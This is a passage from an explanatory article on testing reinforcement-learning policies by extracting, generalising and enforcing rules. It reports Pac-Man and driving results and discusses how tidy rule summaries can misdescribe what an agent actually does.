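2. **Generalise them.** People specify symmetries of the environment. In Pac-Man, rotating the surroundings by 90 degrees should rotate the right action too, so "don't go north if there is a wall to the north" also gives rules for east, south and west.
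3. **Enforce them.** The agent plays again with each generalised set of rules. If the rules prescribe exactly one action, the agent has to take it. Otherwise, it picks the action it rates highest among those the rules don't forbid.

If the agent already followed the general rule, enforcing it would change nothing. A real increase in return therefore means that the agent was breaking the rule in some states and would have done better by obeying it. Tappler and colleagues call this a weakness in the policy. If the return stays the same or falls, that doesn't show that the agent already follows the rule, because it may be breaking a rule that isn't worth following.

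The tests used agents trained with DQN on six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks, with five agents for each. A rule set counted as exposing a weakness if it raised the return significantly, at a threshold of 5%. Random rules of similar lengths served as a comparison. The last two columns give the average return of the agent alone and with a combination of the rule sets that had helped.

| Environment | Rule sets exposing a weakness | Random rule sets doing so | Agent alone | With rules |
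|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small | 13% | 1% | 1,024 | 1,269 |
| Small, no capsules | 11% | 3% | 451 | 636 |
| Pac-Man, medium | 8% | 4% | 1,340 | 1,601 |
| Medium, no capsules | 9% | 0% | 841 | 1,050 |
| Pac-Man, original | 16% | 0% | 1,591 | 2,014 |
| Original, no capsules | 14% | 3% | 785 | 1,195 |
| Highway | 5% | 14% | 42 | 110 |
| Highway, fast version | 12% | 20% | 48 | 194 |
| Merging | 16% | 24% | 24 | 29 |
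| Intersection | 12% | 0% | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Roundabout | 11% | 6% | 361 | 777 |

In Pac-Man, between 8% and 16% of the rule sets exposed a weakness. Lopez-Miguel, Tappler and Bartocci put the share at about 15% in *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning*, above the 12% average in the table. Some of these findings will be due to chance, because a rule set with no effect would pass the test 2.5% or 5% of the time, depending on whether the test is one-sided, and each agent went through roughly 100 tests. Still, the combined rules raised returns by 20% to 52%, while training the Pac-Man agents for twice as long made almost no difference.

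The driving results are harder to interpret because random rules exposed more weaknesses than the generalised ones in three of the five tasks. When a fifth of random rules improve an agent, an improvement is weak evidence of which rule the agent had failed to learn. Perhaps almost any interruption of a bad habit helped. Longer training also improved the driving agents, though less than the rules did.

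#### What the Pac-Man agents had learned

Returns rose in two levels when Tappler and colleagues enforced the rule "don't go north if the nearest food isn't north and there is a wall to the north", along with its equivalents for the other three directions. The agents had learned only narrower rules for some of those directions. In the original level, the rule for avoiding a wall to the south had six conditions, and the rule for the west had four. These are specific refinements without the general rule one would expect them to refine.

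The rules also helped explain reckless play. Pac-Man can safely eat ghosts only while they are "scared", which lasts for a short time after he eats a capsule. Agents trained with PPO often ran into ghosts that weren't scared. On the small level, 78% of the rules extracted from these agents mentioned ghosts, close to the 82% for DQN agents. But only 21% mentioned whether a ghost was scared, compared with 60% for DQN. Tappler and colleagues conclude that the PPO agents rarely consider whether a ghost is scared. That is plausible, but the percentages count features in the rules and don't measure how the network responds to them. A direct test would be to change only the "scared" feature in logged states and check whether the action changes.

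### Tidy parent rules can describe a better agent

Simplifying an explanation can make it inaccurate. A reader who sees rules for avoiding walls in different directions will naturally add a general rule above them, "don't walk into walls". That rule describes how a good player should act, but it is wrong about these agents, which sometimes did walk into walls.

Suppose someone generalises the driving agent's 20 pedestrian states, all of which had a long gap, to "brake for pedestrians". If we then test the agent in 100 new states with a pedestrian in front of the car, a short gap and the lead car pulling away, it might brake in only 40. The rule's precision would be 100% in the log and 40% in the new states. Enforcing the rule would prevent collisions and raise the return, but that improvement should make us doubt that the rule describes the agent.

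A parent rule therefore needs to be tested in states that none of its children cover. For a rule about which action to take, counting how often the agent's action agrees with the rule in those states is enough. This is simpler than LEGIBLE's test and catches rules that the agent breaks without losing any reward. The return is useful afterwards for deciding whether to change the agent. LEGIBLE's test requires discrete actions such as "north" or "brake", although Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mention extending it to continuous actions, which ORCAID's rules describe.

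### When matching the behaviour is enough

Many people can use the rules without knowing how the network works, as long as the new states resemble the logged ones and the rules have passed a test on separate episodes. A passenger who wants to know whether the car will brake in ordinary traffic can use either the tree with the gap or the tree with the lights, because both give the same answers. Knowing which tree matches how the network decides wouldn't change the passenger's predictions.

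The tree fails once the relationship between the features changes. Suppose the network uses the lights and the tree uses the gap. If half the cars ahead had broken lights, the tree's fidelity would fall from 98.5% to about 89%. If only 1% had broken lights, it would fall by 0.2 percentage points, which would be very hard to notice. But in those states the car would fail to brake behind a slowing vehicle, so a rare mismatch can still be dangerous.

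The reply also fails for anyone who wants to change the agent. An engineer who believes the gap explanation might install a better distance sensor to make the car brake more reliably, but this would have no effect on a network that responds to the lights. An investigator who wants to know what would have prevented a crash has the same problem. Both need to know how the agent would act if one feature were different, and they can't learn this from the log if that feature never varied on its own.
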